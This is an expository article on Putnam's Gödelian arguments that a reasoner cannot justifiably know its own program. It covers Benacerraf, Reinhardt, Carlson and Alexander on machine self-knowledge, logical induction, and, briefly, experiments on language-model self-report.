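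The new proof appears in Putnam's chapter of Baaz's collection *Kurt Gödel and the Foundations of Mathematics* (2011). Instead of the old assumption, Putnam assumes only that the same evidence never justifies both a sentence and its negation. Let H be the hypothesis that a certain Turing machine T lists exactly which sentences are justified on which evidence. Suppose H is true and some evidence e justifies believing it. The diagonal method gives a sentence D that is true if and only if T never prints "D is justified on e".

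Suppose first that T prints this. By H, we are justified on e in accepting D, and so in believing that T never prints it. But anyone can prove that T prints it by running T until it does. We would then be justified in believing both that T prints the statement and that T never does, which contradicts the new assumption. So T never prints it.

A person who has the evidence e can follow this reasoning, and is therefore justified on e in believing D, the claim that T never prints "D is justified on e". By H, T must then print "D is justified on e", which contradicts the first half of the proof. So if H is true, no evidence can justify believing it.

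A friend of Putnam's objected that no computable procedure can always tell whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Putnam answered that it is easy to recognise an explicit contradiction, such as a sentence and its negation. This is true once both sentences are in front of us, but no general procedure can tell in advance whether a program will ever produce such a pair. The second half of the proof requires us to be justified in believing that our justified beliefs are consistent, and the fact that they are consistent is not enough.

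### Which assumption causes the contradiction

The same issue arises for the argument that Penrose considered central to *Shadows of the Mind*. Chalmers (1995) restates it in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. Suppose that a formal system F captures my reasoning and that I know this. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added truth "I am F". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But since I know that I am F, my reasoning now amounts to F′, which cannot prove that sentence. Chalmers points out that strictly this shows only that I cannot know that I am F, and that it would rule out even discovering this empirically. Penrose's argument thus comes very close to Putnam's 1985 conclusion.

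Chalmers thinks that Penrose blames the wrong assumption. Following a suggestion of McCullough's, he derives a contradiction without assuming that any formal system captures the reasoner. His argument uses a sentence that is true exactly if the reasoner does not believe it. A reasoner who believed this sentence would also believe that they did not believe it. If reasoners know what they believe, this one would also believe that they did believe it, and so would be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out and conclude that the sentence is true if they are consistent. A reasoner who is certain of being consistent will therefore believe the sentence, and so will be inconsistent. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

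Step 3 of Putnam's 1985 proof needs an assumption of this kind, though only about one sentence. To be justified in believing that P does not accept G, we have to trust that if our competence accepts G, then G is true. This is enough to produce a contradiction. If G is true whenever P accepts it, and G is true only if P does not accept it, then P does not accept G. So G is true, we accept it, and therefore P accepts it. Someone who doubts that their own competence is always right about arithmetic can reject step 3, believe on good evidence that P describes them, and allow that P may accept a few falsehoods, including G. The 1985 proof does not rule out this position. Its conclusion should be that we cannot both know our program and fully trust it, which is close to how McCullough states the limit on human self-knowledge.

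The 2011 proof is harder to reject. It requires us to trust only that our justified beliefs do not directly contradict each other, and it is hard to see how anyone could give up that trust and still regard the beliefs as justified. Chalmers's argument shows that even this much trust can lead to a contradiction without any mention of a program, and Putnam presents an informal paradox about a sentence to the effect that belief in it is unjustified. But these arguments assume that we can always tell what we believe or are justified in believing, and a person can deny that. Someone who accepts Putnam's hypothesis H can no longer make this objection, because if a belief is justified, the machine T will eventually print that it is, and anyone who runs T long enough can see that it has.

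## What a machine can know about itself

Putnam's proofs allow a machine to know a good deal about itself. It might know which state it is in, what its program is, or that its program accepts only truths. It can report its state by following a single instruction, and it can obtain the full text of its program by a standard construction. The difficulties arise when a machine that knows its program also knows that whatever it accepts is true.

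### Reporting a state

In "Minds and Machines", the 1960 paper that also contains his criticism of the Gödelian argument, Putnam imagined a Turing machine that prints "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A. Its machine table makes it print those words in that state, so it does not examine itself first. To find out which of its physical parts are active in state A, it would need sensors and experiments. *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014) credits Putnam's paper with explaining how a machine could match the "privacy" of the mental.

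Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, extended the idea to a community of robots that speak English and know nothing about their physical make-up. A robot calls an object red when the object puts the robot into a certain internal state. If the robot later learns that the object was not red, it says that the object looked red. It never says that an object only seemed to look red, because any state it cannot tell apart from "looks red" counts as "looks red". Putnam thinks this explains why people seem unable to be wrong about how things look to them, without assuming that they have direct access to their own minds.

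Putnam imagined the robots discovering, after centuries of science, that a switch called flip-flop 72 is on whenever something looks red to one of them. A robot can give reasons for saying that flip-flop 72 is on, but not for saying that something looks red. The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that a person reports a sensation because they know they are having it, while the robot's internal state merely causes it to speak. Putnam replied that a robot's report could also depend on other states that play the roles that understanding the words and wanting to report play in people. He put the robots' "knowledge" in quotation marks because he was not claiming to have shown that they were conscious.

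The 1985 proof limits only what the robots can justifiably believe about how they ought to reason, so they could still use ordinary science to discover every switch they contain.

### Obtaining one's own program

It may seem that no program could contain its own text, because the text would have to include a copy of itself, which would include another copy, and so on. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to avoid this. Suppose we want a program that counts the characters in its own text. We first write a program Q that takes any text x, writes down the instruction "run x on the data x", and counts the characters in that instruction. Let q be the text of Q. Our program is then:

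*run q on the data q*

When we run Q, it writes down "run q on the data q" and counts the characters. That text is Q's own program, so Q is counting its own characters. Q contains only one copy of q as data and uses that copy to reconstruct the whole program.

The same trick works for any other task. By Kleene's recursion theorem, every computable procedure f that turns programs into programs has a program e with the same output as f(e). If f takes any text and writes a program that performs the task on that text, then e outputs the result of performing the task on its own text.

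In June 1972, at a meeting devoted to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether there is anything paradoxical about a machine knowing its own program completely. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, takes the question from the logician Hao Wang, who recorded many of Gödel's remarks. If knowing the program just means having its text, Kleene's theorem shows that there is no paradox. But a machine could have the text without knowing that the program is its own. In the theorems discussed below, a machine knows its code if it knows that a particular program prints exactly the sentences that the machine knows.

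Gödel saw that the answer depends on what else the machine knows. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) quotes another remark from Wang's records. Gödel said that if some computer is equivalent to our mathematical intuition, either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly.

### Benacerraf and "know thyself"

Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in 1967 while trying to find out what Lucas's argument really proves. Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003) ends by thanking Putnam for criticising an earlier version. Let S be everything a person can prove, together with whatever follows from it by logic. Benacerraf assumes that people can prove only truths, so S is consistent. Since the person can follow this reasoning, they can prove that S is consistent.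 Now suppose that there is a machine W for which all of the following hold:

- The person can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that everything W prints belongs to S.
- W prints everything in S.

If W prints only members of S, and S is consistent, then W is consistent too. The person can prove that W is consistent and, because they have W's program, can express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). So Con(W) belongs to S, and W prints it. By Gödel's second theorem, W is then inconsistent, and so is S, which contradicts the assumption that S is consistent.

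Benacerraf points out that the contradiction shows only that the three assumptions cannot all be true, so Lucas's conclusion that no machine prints everything in S does not follow. A person might be a Turing machine whose program is too complicated for that person to identify. Benacerraf concludes that if he is a Turing machine, his own nature prevents him from obeying the ancient command "know thyself". If someone showed him a second machine with his program, in a form he could read, he still could not prove both that it includes arithmetic and that he can prove everything it prints.

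This argument concerns only proof, so it does not use Putnam's premise that P captures every kind of justification. Gödel had stated much the same conclusion in a 1951 lecture, saying that we could never know such a machine to be correct "with mathematical certainty". Neither argument excludes ordinary evidence about our program, which Putnam tried to exclude in 1985.

In *Satan stultified* (1968, reprinted 2003), Lucas replied to Benacerraf, accusing him of ω-inconsistency for saying that he is some machine although, for each particular machine, there is an argument that he is not that one. Horsten answers that Benacerraf's position implies that a person cannot prove "I am this one" of any machine, not that they can prove "I am not this one" of every machine. If the person is in fact machine number 7, and can prove only truths, they cannot prove that they are not machine number 7.

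Benacerraf's more serious worry was that two principles lead to a contradiction, which he derives in an appendix using a version of the paradox of the knower. The first principle is that whatever he can prove is true, and the second is that he can prove whatever he has derived from arithmetic and the first. He hoped that enough of these principles would survive to preserve his argument. Later formal work aims to determine exactly which principles about knowledge a machine can hold jointly without contradiction.

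### Knowing the program and knowing one's own truthfulness

The logician William Reinhardt studied these questions in a formal system called Epistemic Arithmetic. It adds a symbol K to the language of Peano arithmetic (PA), where Kφ means that the knower knows the sentence φ. The knower knows the axioms of PA, every truth of logic, and whatever follows from what it knows. Whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Whatever it knows is true, and it knows this as well. These assumptions make the knower highly idealised. As Koellner observes, most truths of logic contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe.

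Reinhardt distinguished three claims that a mechanist might make. In the table, Wₑ is the set of sentences that program number e prints, and "K = Wₑ" means that the knower knows exactly those sentences.

| Claim | In words | Consistent with knowing one's own truthfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃e (K = Wₑ) | The knower is some machine. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| K ∃e (K = Wₑ) | The knower knows that it is some machine. | Yes (Carlson) |
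| ∃e K(K = Wₑ) | There is a particular machine that the knower knows it is. | No (Reinhardt) |

Reinhardt published the negative result in 1985, the same year as Putnam's "Reflexive Reflections". Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof, which begins by supposing that a machine knows that it is program e.

1. Gödel's diagonal method gives a sentence φ that is true exactly if program e does not print φ. Since the machine knows exactly what program e prints, φ is true exactly if the machine does not know φ.
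2. If φ were false, the machine would know φ. But whatever the machine knows is true, so φ would be true. Therefore φ is true.
3. This reasoning uses some arithmetic, the fact that the machine is program e, and the principle "if I know φ, then φ is true". If the machine knows all of these, it can follow the reasoning, and so it knows φ.
4. But φ is true only if the machine does not know φ. This is a contradiction.

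Step 2 requires the machine to be truthful, and step 3 requires it to know that it is truthful. Putnam's 1985 proof needs the same kind of self-trust, as Chalmers's diagnosis suggested. But Reinhardt's theorem is about knowledge, so it does not need Putnam's premise that evidence never justifies a mathematical falsehood. For the same reason, it does not apply to someone whose belief about their program is justified but possibly false.

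Reinhardt also conjectured that a machine could know its own truthfulness and know that it is some machine, as long as it did not know which. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, using deep results about ordinals. More exactly, for every condition on numbers that the machine can express, it can know that some program lists the numbers it knows to satisfy that condition. Similarly, a lottery player knows before the draw that some ticket will win but not which one. In *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013), Alexander proved a weaker version of Carlson's result by more elementary methods. Carlson's result drops Putnam's premise that we are considering a given program P, which we need to construct the sentence G. So a machine can consistently accept that it is a machine.

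Horsten doubts whether Carlson's result settles the matter for human knowledge. In Epistemic Arithmetic, K attaches directly to sentences, so the language cannot express in general that the sentence with a given code number is known. People make such general claims when they say that there are truths nobody can prove. If we add a predicate "the sentence with number n is known", the paradox of the knower returns without any assumption about machines. Horsten thinks Reinhardt's negative result would still hold after this change, but in 2005 nobody had an adequate theory in which to check Carlson's.

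This also helps explain why a machine that learns its own program runs into trouble in Reinhardt's setting. Once the machine knows that it is program e, it can replace "I know this sentence" with "program e prints the sentence with this number". Arithmetic can express the second statement, so the machine gains the self-reference that the symbol K alone did not allow.

### A machine that knows its program

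In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) instead gives up the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness. For each number n, he writes axioms that include PA, the usual rules for K, and the claim that the machine knows exactly the statements program n prints. He leaves out the principle that whatever the machine knows is true. A computer can work out from n a program that lists everything that follows from these axioms. By Kleene's theorem, there is some n for which program n prints exactly the consequences of the axioms for n.

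If the machine knows exactly these consequences, the axiom about its program is true. Alexander checks that the other axioms are also true, so everything the machine knows is true, and it knows its own code. But it does not know that everything it knows is true, since by Reinhardt's theorem it would then be inconsistent.

This machine cannot prove the sentence φ from Reinhardt's proof, although φ is true. It can prove only that φ is true if the principle "if I know φ, then φ is true" holds. Similarly, the machine T that Putnam described in 1960 can prove only that its Gödel sentence is true if T is consistent.

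Step 3 of Putnam's 1985 proof relies on the premise that anyone who accepts P as their competence must trust P not to accept the falsehood G. Alexander drops this premise, and the resulting machine is a consistent model of someone who knows their program but does not fully trust it. However, Alexander puts the statement about the program into the axioms, so the result shows that such knowledge is possible but not how anyone could reach it from evidence.

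If the machine is consistent, it also cannot know that its knowledge contains no contradiction. It knows its code, and knows that it knows whatever follows from what it knows, so it can carry out the reasoning of Gödel's second theorem about its own knowledge. Putnam's 2011 proof assumes that we trust our justified beliefs not to contradict each other, and this machine lacks that trust in what it knows. Anyone who offers it as a model of human self-knowledge has to accept that we lack this trust too, or explain how we differ.

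Aldini, Fano and Graziani describe a special case in which a machine knows both its own code and that what it knows is true. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits such exceptions. It implies that Alexander's machine can know "if I know φ, then φ is true" only when it already knows φ. For example, the machine knows that if it knows 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2, but this gives it no new reason to trust itself.

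A machine can know more about another machine than about itself. Alexander also reports that there are sequences of machines in which each one knows the exact code of every machine in the sequence and the truthfulness of those below it in a certain ordering. This works only if the ordering has no endless descent. Like McCullough's outside observer, a machine in such a sequence can know both the program and the truthfulness of a lower machine.

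### Probabilities instead of acceptance

Putnam's version of the 1985 proof for degrees of confirmation uses a sentence that is true exactly if no evidence confirms it above 0.5. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a computable method, called a logical inductor, that gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability and revises the probabilities each day. They treat a probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The method has to set prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

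A logical inductor's probabilities are the outputs of a program, so arithmetic can describe them, and the inductor learns to have accurate beliefs about them. For instance, after enough time, if its probability for a sentence on a given day is comfortably between 0.6 and 0.7, it will be almost certain that day that the probability is in that range. It can still be unsure when the probability is very close to 0.6 or 0.7, although the margin of error shrinks with time.

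This margin is how the inductor handles paradox. For each day n, consider a sentence that is true exactly if the inductor gives it a probability below 0.5 on day n. If the prices of these sentences stayed clearly below 0.5, the sentences would be true and a trader could keep buying at a profit; if the prices stayed clearly above 0.5, a trader could profit by selling. The prices therefore converge to 0.5, and the inductor cannot predict which side they will fall on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to a brain scanner that labels a claim true if you believe it less than 80%. Your belief should settle so close to 80% that you are unsure what the scanner will find.

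Putnam's sentence is harder because it concerns all possible evidence rather than a single day. Its closest counterpart is true if and only if the inductor never gives it a probability above 0.5. If the inductor ever gives it a higher probability, the sentence is false, and its probability will later fall towards zero as the inductor checks its own past values. Otherwise the sentence is true, but the inductor never rates it as more likely than not. Putnam's program P must likewise either accept a falsehood or miss a truth.

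But this choice does not lead to a contradiction here. A good reasoner who gives many sentences a probability of 0.6 should expect about 40% of them to be false. Putnam's assumption that evidence never justifies a mathematical falsehood is therefore unreasonable if "justifies" means "makes more likely than not". An inductor's probabilities can also change without new observations, just because it calculates for longer. Putnam's 2011 proof does not allow for this, because it treats whatever anyone could prove by running T as already justified on the evidence e.

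Logical induction thus avoids the contradiction by dropping Putnam's premise that whatever is justified is true. This weakens his conclusion but does not overturn it. The inductor can have increasingly accurate beliefs about what its own program does, but it does not become certain that its axioms are sound. If it starts from PA, the probability it assigns to the consistency of PA never converges to 1. Logical induction is also an incomplete description of competence, because it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences but provides no method for weighing experiments or testimony.

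### Self-report in language models

Experiments have also tested what language models can report about themselves. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on economic choices in which the preferred answer was always the riskier one, without describing this pattern. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as risk-seeking. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal processing and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. These reports concern one trained tendency or one internal state, as when Putnam's robots say that something looks red. Putnam's theorem is about whether an ideal reasoner could justifiably accept a complete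 program for its own competence. It allows a machine to report its states without error, so even a perfect score would not refute it, and the failures do not confirm it.
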